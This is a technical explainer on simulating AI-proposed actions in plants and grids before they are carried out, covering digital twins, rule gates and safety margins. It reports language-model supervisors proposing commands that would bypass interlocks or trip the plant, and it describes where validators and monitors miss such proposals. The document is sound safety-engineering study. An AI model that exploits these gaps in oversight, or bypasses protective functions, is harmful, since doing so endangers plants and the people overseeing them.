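# Simulating AI-Proposed Physical Actions Before Execution: Simulator Accuracy, Error Growth and Safety Margins

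## What it means to simulate an action before carrying it out

An AI system that helps run a chemical plant, a power grid or a robot can suggest actions with physical consequences. Pre-execution simulation screens each suggested action by running it through a fast computer model, starting from present conditions. If the predicted result is unsafe, the control system refuses the action. Engineers have used models to choose control moves since the 1970s, but using them to vet moves chosen by an AI is newer. The protection this gives depends on how closely the model matches the physical system over the period it has to predict.

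Suppose a reactor whose reaction gives off heat is running at 140 °C, and an automatic trip shuts it down at 150 °C. An AI proposes raising the feed rate to make more product. A simulator predicts that the temperature will peak at 142 °C in 20 minutes and then level off. When does that prediction justify raising the feed rate?

The predicted 142 °C is 8 °C below the trip temperature. Whether that margin is large enough depends on how wrong the simulator tends to be 20 minutes after a feed increase, on this reactor in its present condition. The proposal looks fine if comparable predictions have never missed by more than 1 °C, but if some have missed by 10 °C, the reactor could still shut down.

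### The reactor example in technical terms

The *plant* is the real physical system, which here consists of the vessel, its contents, the cooling circuit and the valves. The AI's suggestion is called a *proposal* until something carries it out.

The *state* is the set of quantities the simulator needs to predict what comes next. Temperature alone is not enough, because two reactors can both be at 140 °C while one holds far more unreacted feed and so has more heat still to release. Instruments rarely measure the whole state. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that has long been a test case in control research. Its state has 50 quantities, and its instruments provide 41 noisy measurements. On a real plant, software has to estimate the missing quantities, and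 the simulation starts from that estimate.

A *rollout* is one simulated run. If the simulator works in one-minute steps, it takes the current state, applies the higher feed and predicts the state a minute later. It then starts from that prediction to get the next minute, and continues until it has taken twenty steps. It uses no new measurements after the start, so errors in the first nineteen steps carry into the predicted temperature at minute 20. The rollout's *horizon* is how far ahead it predicts. A 10-minute horizon would stop before the peak, while a 20-minute horizon would reach it but still miss a problem that takes an hour to develop, such as a downstream storage tank slowly filling.

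*Model mismatch* is any difference between the simulator's behaviour and the plant's. Suppose deposits have built up on the reactor's cooling coil, but the simulator still uses the heat-removal figure for a clean coil. The rollout shows 142 °C, but the real reactor reaches 151 °C. The rollout would look normal, because the arithmetic is correct for a reactor with a clean coil.

Measurements can reduce the mismatch between a simulator and the plant it models. A simulator that is continually updated with measurements from one particular plant is usually called a *digital twin*, though usage varies. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter scheme in which a "digital model" has no automatic link to the plant, a "digital shadow" receives data from it, and only a "digital twin" exchanges data in both directions. For a safety check, the link from plant to simulator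 matters most. New temperature readings sent over that link correct the simulation's starting temperature, but they correct the figure for the cooling coil only if the twin is built to re-estimate it.

The usual way to allow for the remaining error is to require a *margin*, a minimum distance between every predicted peak and the *protective limit*, which here is the 150 °C at which the trip acts. With a 5 °C margin, the check accepts predicted peaks up to 145 °C, so the feed increase passes. With a 12 °C margin, it accepts peaks only up to 138 °C, so the feed increase fails, as would leaving the reactor unchanged at 140 °C.

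A wider margin therefore makes the check less likely to pass an unsafe action (a *false acceptance*) but more likely to refuse a safe one (a *false rejection*). Wrongly refusing a feed increase loses some production, but the loss can be much greater when something has already broken and the proposed action would fix it. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) points out that when an AI operator is responding to a fault, an over-strict check can block the intervention that would have saved the plant from a shutdown. So a check also needs a *fallback* for when no proposal passes, and doing nothing is a safe fallback only if the plant is safe when left alone.

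### The layers of control in a plant

When an AI proposes raising the feed, a separate control layer normally turns the valve. Industrial sites divide control into layers that work at different speeds. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes a typical hierarchy in which basic controllers act every second, a layer that keeps the process within its constraints acts every minute, and economic optimisation runs hourly for a single unit and daily for the whole site.

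The fast layer consists of regulatory loops. Each loop compares a measurement, such as a flow or a temperature, with a target called the setpoint, and adjusts a valve or heater to reduce the difference. The supervisory layer above covers decisions about which setpoints to use, when to start a standby pump and whether to cut production. Some of these decisions are automated, but human operators usually make them when equipment fails. Researchers have placed AI systems in this supervisory layer. In the running example, the AI proposes a higher feed setpoint and a flow controller moves the valve.

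The safety instrumented system operates alongside both, with its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers. It brings the plant to a safe state at fixed limits, regardless of commands from the other layers. The 150 °C trip is part of this system.

Vyas and Mercangöz used a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone, with eight regulatory loops, 22 alarms and eleven protective interlocks (automatic overrides that act at set limits). Each command passes through four stages. The regulatory controller issues a request, the supervisor (here a language model) may alter it within permitted ranges, any active interlock overrides the result, and the equipment then delivers what it physically can. The language model cannot bypass an interlock or change the limit at which it acts. When the simulated reactor reaches 348 K (about 75 °C), an interlock stops the heating and starts emergency cooling,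 and it does not reset until the temperature falls below 345 K.

Simulating an action first is useful mainly for keeping the plant from needing its last defences, such as the trip. The permitted ranges already stop extreme requests, but they limit only what the AI may ask for. Vyas and Mercangöz note that a request inside the range can still send the process outside safe limits, because the outcome depends on the state at the time. The trip acts if things go wrong, but Alhazmi points out that an emergency shutdown stops production and exposes equipment to risks of its own, which is a reason to avoid needing one. A trip can also fail to protect the plant, for example when an interlock fully opens a vent that has lost most of its capacity. Whether simulation should also count as one of the last defences is a separate and harder question.

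### From choosing actions to vetting them

Industry first adopted the idea of simulating ahead as a way to choose actions. In model predictive control, as Qin and Badgwell define it, a computer uses an explicit model of the process to predict the plant's response, calculates the best sequence of future adjustments, and sends only the first one to the plant. It repeats the calculation at the next interval with new measurements. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) traces the method's best-known early form to a 1969 thesis proposal by Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell. Cutler managed the catalytic cracking unit at Shell's New Orleans refinery, and he got the chance to test the method there in 1973, when a strike kept the staff locked in for three or four months and he needed nobody's permission. Model predictive control is now the most widely used method for controlling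 many interacting variables at once.

Its commercial appeal has always involved operating close to limits. The most profitable operating point of a process unit is often right at a constraint, and the early industrial developers found that they made money by moving setpoints closer to constraints without crossing them. The same is true of the reactor at 140 °C, where an accurate simulator is valuable partly because it lets the plant run nearer to the trip, although this leaves less room for simulator error.

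Model predictive control can tolerate an imperfect model because it carries out only a small part of its plan before measuring again and replanning. Cutler's 1969 proposal already required feedback to compensate for prediction errors. A check on an action proposed by another system may have to rely on a longer prediction. If the feed increase takes 20 minutes to show its full effect, the approval depends on the full 20-minute prediction, and later measurements help only if they reveal an error while there is still time to reverse the action.

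*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a "predictive safety filter" that vets control inputs chosen by any learning algorithm, or by a human such as a student driver. The filter lets an input through if a safe way back still exists afterwards, and otherwise changes it as little as it can. It doesn't need to be able to perform the task. Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that keeping a system safe is in general easier than controlling it well, which is a good reason to separate the two when nobody can inspect how the proposing system works. They demonstrated the filter on a simulated pendulum.

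### The gatekeeper proposals

In 2024 two related documents applied the idea to advanced AI. One was *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme of the same name at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research. It proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the real-world consequences of another AI's behaviour and keep that AI within agreed limits. Suggested early uses included balancing electricity grids.

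In its main form, the gatekeeper would prove before deployment that the probability of an unsafe course of events stays below a chosen figure for every starting condition in a defined family. This is a more ambitious goal than testing one proposal at a time in a simulator. A footnote describes a version closer to the reactor check, in which a verifier must certify, before each action is sent, that a backup controller could still very likely return the system to safety afterwards. If the certification fails or runs out of time, the backup controller takes over.

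*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general framework, which has three parts: a world model of how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a guarantee that the AI meets the specification. In the reactor example, the simulator is the world model and "stay below 150 °C" is the specification. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so a flawless proof for a reactor with a clean cooling coil gives little assurance about a reactor with a dirty one.

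Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over twenty one-minute steps, this lower bound is about 82% if ε is 1% and about 98% if ε is 0.1%. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, which someone still has to determine for each plant.

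Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. First, the guarantee can account for the world model's uncertainty. Second, any approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. Third, an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that the world is predictable enough to model. The third reply concerns AI takeover scenarios and offers little to a plant engineer, whose reactor can be dangerous without being predictable. The first two also apply to the reactor, but they are reasons to state the simulator's error and don't make it small. Dalrymple's thesis had limited its early demonstrations to phenomena that are predictable in principle, excluding those "swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions".

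Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025) that the programme had since cancelled a funding round for specialised AI systems, shortly before applications closed. General-purpose models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple now thought many of the needed abilities would be developed without ARIA's money. The programme would instead extend its mathematical assurance toolkit beyond the control of physical systems, with a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration.

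The programme's second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, confirms the shift. The programme is moving £18 million from the cancelled work to tooling, and the thesis calls timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "less likely". The programme will now focus first on cybersecurity and turn to physical systems such as plants and grids as the tools mature, possibly using a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller, all certified together. Neither document attributes the change to a failed attempt to model a physical plant, so it is not evidence against simulating actions first.

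### Language models as plant supervisors

Research groups now use language models to propose supervisory actions and test the proposals in a simulator first, mostly on simulated plants. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) did this for a clogged pipe in a mixing unit in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*. Researchers have also begun to use physical equipment. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o compared live sensor data from a test facility with a digital twin's predictions and advised the operators, who still made the decisions.

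Vendors describe the same check for factories. According to OEM Magazine's *Siemens* (2026), Annemarie Breu of Siemens told an automation trade show that a simulation based on physics and chemistry can run an AI's suggestion a few steps ahead and accept or reject it before it reaches the controls. The article gives a customer's figures for throughput gains from digital twins, but no error rate for the simulations that would vet the suggestions. The American agency CISA and eight other security agencies, from seven countries in all, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers language models and AI agents in industrial control.

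Research so far provides more evidence about the language models than about the simulators. Vyas and Mercangöz gave their digital twin the same equations as the plant it represented, and Alhazmi gave the simulator the exact starting state and the current disturbance for every rollout. Both chose these conditions to study the AI's decisions without model error. The conditions don't hold in a real reactor, where a dirty cooling coil, for example, can make the plant behave differently from its model.

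## How a proposed action is simulated and judged

The reactor example had one proposal and one predicted temperature. A working check also needs a criterion for judging the prediction and a rule for what to do after rejecting a proposal. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a loop. A language model proposes an action, and a separate validator program accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model receives the reason and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, control passes to a fallback that engineers designed in advance.

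### The procedure step by step

Software first checks that the plant could carry out the proposal. In *OperAItor*, the acetone-plant study by Vyas and Mercangöz, a proposal contains at most three commands, such as a new setpoint or an order to start a standby pump. The software rejects any command that names unknown equipment or sets a value outside the permitted range.

Next, the check copies the plant's current state and any fault already present into the simulator. The copy in *OperAItor* leaves out later events, including the end of the fault. Each rollout therefore predicts what will happen if the present fault continues and nothing else goes wrong.

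The copy can go out of date before the check finishes. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had language models control two small laboratory heaters, which stayed on while the model worked out its next command. The temperatures drifted from the ones the model was reasoning about, which led to more retries. Decisions took an average of 34 seconds with the real heaters and 12 seconds with their digital twin.

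The simulator runs the proposal and, separately, "no action", both from the copied state. It needs the no-action run because a faulty plant may be heading for a shutdown anyway. For example, if the simulated reactor trips 25 minutes after a cut in feed but would trip in 12 minutes without it, the cut delays the trip, so the trip is not a reason to refuse the cut.

Power-grid researchers make the same comparison. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a "do-nothing agent" as a standard baseline. The comparison is fair only if every run starts from the same state. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) checked for this on a small simulated grid, using 2,860 starting states with eight simulated branches each. Replaying a starting state reproduced it exactly, the do-nothing branch matched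 the recorded events over five steps, and the order of the branches made no difference.

The check then tests each run against limits. *OperAItor* counts a proposal as restoring operation if every recovery target returns to an acceptable value and stays there for at least 2 minutes. The run must also stay inside the protective limits and raise no new high-priority alarm. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas and colleagues add tests of how long the recovery takes, how far a value overshoots its target and how heavily the action uses the valves.

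Often no proposal passes every test, so the check has to rank imperfect ones. *OperAItor* gives each candidate a list of five entries, where smaller is better:

(does it trip, −time of trip, unmet targets, fraction of the run spent outside the acceptable region, J)

The last entry, J, measures how abnormal the plant's readings are at the end. It is T²/T²_lim + Q/Q_lim, where T² is large when readings move unusually far in familiar patterns and Q is large when they move in combinations that normal operation does not produce. T²_lim and Q_lim are the alarm thresholds. The check compares the actions' first entries and goes on to the next only to break a tie. Suppose cutting the feed avoids a trip but leaves four targets unmet, while opening a vent meets every target and then trips the plant after 28 minutes. Cutting the feed ranks higher because it avoids the trip. If both actions led to a trip,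 the one with the later trip would rank higher.

The grid controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) uses a single number instead. It simulates each action two steps (10 minutes) ahead, and one of its two scores is the highest loading on any line during that time. The other rewards spare capacity and penalises overloads heavily, with a larger penalty for a line that has nearly used up its permitted time in overload. Both scores are infinite if a simulated step ends the run, so spare capacity cannot offset that outcome.

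### Rejection, retries and fallback

In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend that a rejection tell the model which limit the rollout breached, by how much and on which actuator. The model then reaches an acceptable proposal much faster than after a bare refusal. This feedback matters more for rollouts than for rule checks, because a rule check takes almost no time to repeat, while rollouts are slow enough that there is time for only a few.

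*OperAItor* allows four proposals per decision, and *From Detection to Action* allows five retries. Feedback on a failed proposal can correct a slip, but it doesn't help if the model keeps misunderstanding the fault. Vyas and colleagues simulated a reactor whose cooling valve had stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1-mini found acceptable setpoints in all ten runs, typically after about two retries. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of ten runs, and none of its runs that needed a retry recovered.

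Vyas and Mercangöz saw something similar in 2025, when they tested whether models could find a valid path through a diagram of operating modes. On diagrams with 20 modes and 190 permitted transitions, the small model Llama 3.2 3B found a valid path on the first attempt 25% of the time. Five retries raised that to only 30%. In most retries across the study, the model produced a path that it had been told in earlier feedback to avoid. Retries also increase the chance that an imperfect simulator will approve an unsafe proposal.

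When the attempts run out, most designs send no new command and leave the regulatory loops and interlocks running. Others hand over to a human operator or a cautious preset policy. The twin in *OperAItor* can also send the best-ranked proposal when none fully restores operation, provided that the proposal's rollout is better than the no-action run. The system then decides again 10 minutes later. This suits a plant that is already in trouble, where a partial remedy may be better than waiting for a complete one.

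### Rule checks and rollouts

A rule check tests a proposed action against a written description of the plant. It can confirm that the valve exists, that the plant may switch from its present operating mode to the next, and that the setpoint is in range, but it cannot predict what the plant will do afterwards. The tutorial gives the example of a temperature setpoint that passes the rule check but cannot be reached because the cooling is already at its maximum. A rollout would show that the temperature does not come down as intended.

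The choice between rules and a rollout depends partly on the decision. If the model only has to pick a route through a fixed set of operating modes, rules catch most of the likely errors, such as an invented valve or a forbidden transition. If it has to pick setpoints, the errors are in how the plant responds, and only a rollout will reveal them. Most plants need both, and the faster test can come first. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* describes a grid agent that ranks switching actions by a quick estimate of how they would redistribute overloads, then simulates only the top few.

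Rules also cover matters that a simulation of the physics leaves out. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, set out a series of gates for industrial advice from language models, and *OperAItor* uses a version of them called ADMIT:

- T0 checks that the written record of the proposed action is complete.
- T1 checks that the evidence it cites exists and supports this kind of command. The language model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence.
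- T2 checks that the record identifies the relevant hazard.
- T3 checks authority, operating mode, procedures and whether the action is reversible.
- T4 checks the predicted consequences, which in *OperAItor* means a 30-minute rollout.

A proposal that fails any gate is rejected, however well it does on the others. Requests to hold, verify a reading or escalate to a human count as proper actions, so a model can pass by declining to intervene. The plant's profile sets the horizon for T4, and the system under test cannot shorten it to leave out delayed harm.

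Rules, like simulators, can be wrong about a plant. Misra and colleagues warn that incomplete procedures or incorrect limits in the profile can produce misleading verdicts. Vyas and Mercangöz gave the gates one deliberately inadmissible proposal for each of their 20 fault scenarios, and the gates blocked 12 and missed eight. Of the 12 blocked proposals, four tried to bypass a protective function, six asked for an emergency measure without the required evidence, and two skipped steps in a procedure.

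The T4 gate in *OperAItor* needs a way to compare a temperature with a pressure or a level. It does this by scaling each variable's distance from its limit. For a variable with an upper limit, the normalised margin is

m = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)

and for a lower limit it is

m = (value − limit) / (normal value − limit).

The margin is 1 at the normal operating point, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. At each moment the gate takes the smallest margin of any variable, and then takes the lowest point that this reaches during the 30 minutes. It rejects a proposal if the rollout crosses a protective limit, or if

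lowest margin with the proposal < lowest margin with no action − 0.2.

The reactor normally runs at 140 °C and trips at 150 °C, so a predicted peak of 142 °C gives a margin of 0.8. If the reactor would stay at 140 °C without the feed increase, with a margin of 1, the increase just passes. A predicted peak of 143 °C would fail.

The 0.2 limits how much worse than no action a proposal may be. It does not allow for simulator error, and it stops having any effect when the plant is close to its limits. If the margin in the no-action run already falls to 0.2 or less, the formula allows the proposal's margin to fall to zero. The only remaining test is then the protective limit itself, and a rollout that ends barely inside it would pass. That is tolerable with an exact simulator, but with an inexact one the gate would have no allowance for error just when the plant was nearest to a trip.

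T4 can also reject actions that the twin would rank highly. Suppose the plant will trip in 10 minutes with no action and in 25 minutes with the proposed one. The twin ranks the proposal above no action because the later trip leaves more time for a repair, but T4 rejects it because the rollout crosses a limit.

A third method is to have a language model judge the proposal, which needs neither written rules nor a simulator. The model has to predict the physics from a description, and its prediction can be far off. In the heater study, the equations gave a temperature rise of about half a degree over 27 seconds, while the language model predicted 3.7 degrees. Some of its calculations left out heat losses, and others used a single step for the whole period.

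### The OperAItor experiment

Vyas and Mercangöz compared these methods on the same simulated plant. Its reactor converts isopropanol to acetone and hydrogen, and a ten-tray distillation column then separates the acetone from the remaining isopropanol. The model has 113 variables and normally advances in six-second steps. Each of five liquid streams has a duty pump and a standby pump. Six of the eleven interlocks shut down the plant when triggered, which ends the run.

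Ten of the 20 fault scenarios had a single fault, and the other ten had two or three. The faults included failed pumps, a leaking drum, a stuck heater, a pressure sensor that read low and a condenser that lost most of its cooling. Each fault lasted until at least 10 minutes after the untended plant would have tripped, so an agent could not succeed by waiting. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

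GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B proposed the actions. Each model ran with five validation setups: the basic executability check alone, a second call to the same model as judge, the digital twin with its 30-minute rollout, the rule gates T0 to T3, and the same gates plus T4.

The researchers also used two decision schedules. Under the repeated schedule, which they tried only with GPT-5 nano, the model could act every 5 minutes while monitoring software still detected a fault. Under the event-driven schedule, the model made one decision when a fault appeared, and another only if a top-priority alarm or a new pump failure followed. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

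| Model and schedule | No validation | Language-model judge | Digital twin | Gates T0–T3 | Gates T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

With repeated decisions, the twin cut the number of stops from 9 to 5, and the judge raised it to 11. The judge had approved some proposals that led to trips and rejected others that might have prevented them. With event-driven decisions, the twin did not change the number of stops for the three stronger models, and savings fell by about $1,000 in each case, out of more than $230,000. Llama 3.2 3B had one fewer stop with the twin.

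The contrast is likely because a model acting every 5 minutes has many more chances to do harm. In one scenario, the reactor's hydrogen vent lost most of its capacity. Without validation, GPT-5 nano responded by repeatedly cutting throughput and changing the pressure setpoint, which slowly upset the balance between the reactor and the column. A drum in the column section ran low and tripped the plant at about 237 minutes, after the original fault had ended. With the judge, the plant tripped in the same way at about 246 minutes, but with the twin it kept running.

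Under the event-driven schedule, no validator could have prevented many of the remaining failures, because a validator can reject a bad proposal but depends on the language model to produce a good one. The three stronger models could handle a failed pump by starting the standby pump. Most of the failures came from seven scenarios, four with a loss of condenser cooling and three with a leaking drum. For the four condenser scenarios, a separate search found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within limits.

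The two schedules also differed in how the system diagnosed faults and worded rejections, so timing alone may not explain the contrast. Even under the repeated schedule, the twin accepted the first proposal as a full recovery in only 3% of decisions, so it seldom worked as a simple accept-or-reject test. Much of its work involved revised proposals and partial remedies, so ranking proposals against no action matters at least as much as the pass mark.

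Adding a rollout to the rule gates did not clearly help either. T0–T4 produced more stops than T0–T3 in three of the five rows and fewer in one, even though its simulator was exact. Some of the difference may be chance. But T4 rejects any action whose rollout crosses a limit, even if the action would have delayed the crossing, so it may prevent some recoveries.

Llama 3.2 3B gained most from the rule gates, going from 13 stops to 7. In the four scenarios with one failed pump, it did nothing when run without validation, but with the gates it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. Filling in the required record may have steered it towards a sensible command, but the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of the gates' refusals.

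### The leaking drum

A leak in the reflux drum shows what a rollout can catch. The drum collects liquid condensed from the top of the distillation column. Some of this liquid returns to the column as reflux, and the rest leaves as product. In this scenario, the drum starts leaking 10 minutes into the run. With no agent, its level falls low enough to trip the plant at about 46 minutes.

Without validation, GPT-5 nano lowered the setpoint for the drum's level. The level controller, working as designed, then drew off more liquid from a drum that was already losing it. The trip came at about 23 minutes, which was 13 minutes after the leak started. Without the action, it would have come 36 minutes after the leak started.

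A range check would not have blocked this command, because lowering the level setpoint is routine and the permitted range extends well below the normal level. The command was harmful in combination with the leak. In a 30-minute rollout, the drum would have run low much sooner than with no action, so the proposal would have ranked below doing nothing. With the twin in place, the system chose to reduce throughput and raise the temperature setpoint at the top of the column, which reduced the demand for reflux and kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

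More information did not reliably prevent this kind of mistake. Vyas and Mercangöz also tested GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini on six scenarios that had gone wrong, giving them extra material on the control loops and the process. In several trials, both models still proposed more reflux while the drum was draining. However, GPT-5 nano with the T0–T3 gates survived the leak under the event-driven schedule, so a good action did not always require a rollout.

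### How far the OperAItor results carry over

Each combination of model, validator and scenario was run only once. Language model outputs and disturbances vary from run to run, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The drop from 9 to 5 is larger, but it too comes from a single pass through 20 scenarios.

The larger limit is that the twin was an exact copy. It used the plant's own equations and started from the plant's true state, including quantities that no instrument measured. The simulated clock also stopped while the model and the validator worked, so the copied state never went out of date. The results show what a check can do when its predictions are right, but not how quickly the benefit shrinks as the predictions get worse.

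The twin was also given the fault that had occurred. On a real plant, a person or a diagnostic system has to identify the fault before a simulator can include it. The rule-based diagnosis in *OperAItor* ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios. In the other six, a twin that relied on the top-ranked fault would have simulated the wrong one. Vyas and colleagues also point out in *From Detection to Action* that a twin can test an action only against faults that somebody has already modelled.

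Even an exact twin could not predict events beyond its 30-minute horizon. With no agent and the vent fault left in place, the trip occurred at 178 minutes, so a no-action rollout early in that scenario would show no trip. The ranking would then have to be based on unmet targets and abnormal readings.

### A simulator that was deliberately wrong

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, tested a safety check whose simulator did not match the system it protected. Roll-to-roll machines print or coat a long film as it passes over motor-driven rollers, and the wrong tension can wrinkle or tear the film. A language model proposes new settings for the controller that drives the rollers, and a safety filter tries them in simulation first.

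The filter approves a change only if it meets three conditions. The motor torques, and the rate at which they change, must stay within limits. The new settings must beat the current ones on a combined measure of tracking error, overshoot and settling time, so the current controller plays the part of the no-action run. And the result must hold up when the simulator's parameters are somewhat wrong:

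max over ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε of |y(θ + Δθ) − y_ref| < δ

Here θ is the set of parameters, such as friction and the stiffness of the film, and Δθ is an error in them. The output y is the tension and speed, and y_ref is the target. The filter searches all parameter errors up to size ε for the largest deviation from the target, and requires that deviation to stay below a tolerance δ. This directly allows for model mismatch; such an allowance was not needed for the twin in *OperAItor*. The method works only if ε is at least as large as the simulator's real error, and only for errors that a change in parameters can represent.

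To make the test harder, Li and colleagues gave the simulator parameters that they report were wrong by 8.3 to 50%, although they had a better model with errors of 1.4 to 8.6%. Friction was 10 in the simulator and 15 in the "real" system, and each span of film was 1.0 metre long instead of 1.2. The random disturbances in the simulator were a fifth as strong as those in the "real" system.

In the simulator, the chosen controller had a typical tension error of 0.38 newtons. On the "real" system, its error in the tension test was initially 2.36 newtons, about six times as large. The language model then examined the recorded response and proposed new settings, which went through the filter before use. After two rounds the error had fallen to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a model predictive controller under the same conditions. In a second test, in which the film sped up tenfold, three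 rounds reduced the error from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons.

So a simulator can be badly wrong about how large an error will be and still be useful for telling which of two settings is better. That is encouraging for ranking proposals, but less helpful for checking a fixed limit such as the reactor's 150 °C trip, where the size of the prediction matters. The controller also took new measurements from the "real" system after each round, so the simulator never had to be right for long without correction.

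The paper claims that simulation in the loop ensures "zero unsafe deployments", but it reports only how well the approved settings performed. It does not report how many bad changes the filter passed or how many good ones it refused.

The "real" system was also a simulation. The abstract mentions validation with a "lab-scale" system, but the section on the tests describes a simulation study, and the conclusion lists trials on physical equipment as future work. The simulator and the "real" system used the same equations with different parameter values, so they shared assumptions, such as that the film never slips on the rollers. If the film did slip on a real machine, adjusting the simulator's friction or stiffness could not fully correct the resulting error.

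## Where a fast simulator's errors come from

Li and colleagues made their roll-to-roll simulator wrong mainly by changing numbers in equations that were otherwise correct. The simulator of a working plant can be wrong in more ways than that. Suppose again that a rollout predicts a peak of 142 °C and the real reactor reaches 151 °C. The 9 °C error could come from any of four places:

- Starting state: the vessel held more unreacted feed than the simulator assumed.
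- Equations and parameters: the simulator assumed a clean cooling coil, but the coil was dirty.
- Numerical method: the time steps were too long for the calculation to follow the temperature accurately.
- Delay: the reactor warmed up while the check was running, so the feed increase began from a higher temperature than the simulated one.

The peak temperature alone does not reveal the source of the error, and each source needs its own remedy. A better thermometer won't correct a wrong reaction equation, for example. Errors can also combine. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle it can no longer see. If the robot's internal state has lost the obstacle's position, its model predicts a clear path, and a delay in execution may then leave too little time to stop.

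### Estimating the starting state

A state estimator is software that combines measurements with a model of the plant to estimate the quantities no instrument measures, so that a rollout can start from a complete state.

The best-known estimator, the Kalman filter, alternates between predicting and correcting. Suppose the model runs forward from the last estimate and predicts 141 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C, while the thermometer reads 143 °C, with a typical error of 2 °C. The filter gives more weight to the prediction because its typical error is smaller, so it moves the estimate only a fifth of the way towards the reading, to 141.4 °C. The fraction is the prediction's squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors, 1² / (1² + 2²).

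The filter also uses the same 2 °C disagreement to correct quantities that no instrument measures. If the model links extra heat to extra unreacted feed, a reading above the prediction raises the estimate of unreacted feed in the vessel. The basic filter assumes linear equations, so for a nonlinear plant engineers often use an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the equations with a linear approximation around the current estimate.

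A moving-horizon estimator looks back over a window of recent data instead of correcting one reading at a time. As *LPV Updates for Sequentially Linearized Moving Horizon Estimation of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) describes it, the estimator uses only the measurements and control inputs inside the window, which moves forward by one step each time. It searches for the history of the plant that makes this total as small as possible:

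(departure from the earlier estimate at the window's start)² + sum of (departures from the model)² + sum of (departures from the measurements)²

Engineers weight each term by how much they trust its source. The search takes more computation than a Kalman filter, but it can revise an earlier estimate when later readings contradict it.

Standard moving-horizon estimation treats the model and its parameters as known, according to *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (2026), and so does the basic Kalman filter. An error in the model can therefore cause an error in the starting state too. If a coil is dirty but the model assumes it is clean, the reactor keeps running hotter than predicted, and the filter may compensate by raising its estimate of unreacted feed. The estimate then matches the current temperature for the wrong reason, and a rollout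 of a feed increase starts with errors in both the model and the state. *A Tutorial to Multirate Extended Kalman Filter Design* (2025) includes this problem in its tests for biogas plants by setting the filter's model parameters 10, 20 and 30% above the values that generated the data.

Estimators can average out random sensor noise, but a constant offset looks like a real change unless another measurement contradicts it. In one of the *OperAItor* faults, the reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar low. At the normal pressure of 3.0 bar, the controller receives a reading of 1.8 bar and closes the hydrogen vent to bring the reading back up. When the reading reached 3.0 bar, the true pressure would be 4.2 bar, which is above the first interlock at 4.0 bar and 0.15 bar below the pressure that stops the plant. A rollout started from the 3.0 bar reading would show a reactor at its normal pressure.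 Vyas and Mercangöz avoided this problem by copying the plant's true state into the twin.

Other instruments can reveal such an offset. In a separate test, the monitoring software confirmed the pressure-sensor fault within a minute because the pressure no longer matched the other readings. It took 8.5 minutes to confirm that a vent was gradually losing capacity. A rollout started during that time would have simulated a healthy vent, unless something else had already revealed the fault.

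A monitor can detect that something is wrong without identifying the fault, because different faults can have similar early symptoms. The diagnostic methods sometimes confused a restricted vent with a pressure sensor that reads low, for example. The rule-based diagnosis ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. All three methods had at least one true fault among their top three guesses in every scenario. It would therefore be safer to simulate each proposal under several candidate faults than under only the most likely one, although simulating three would take about three times as much computing. Switch positions should be checked as carefully as temperatures and pressures. Before the North American blackout of August 2003, a regional coordinator's grid model still showed a failed line as in service.

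### What fast models leave out

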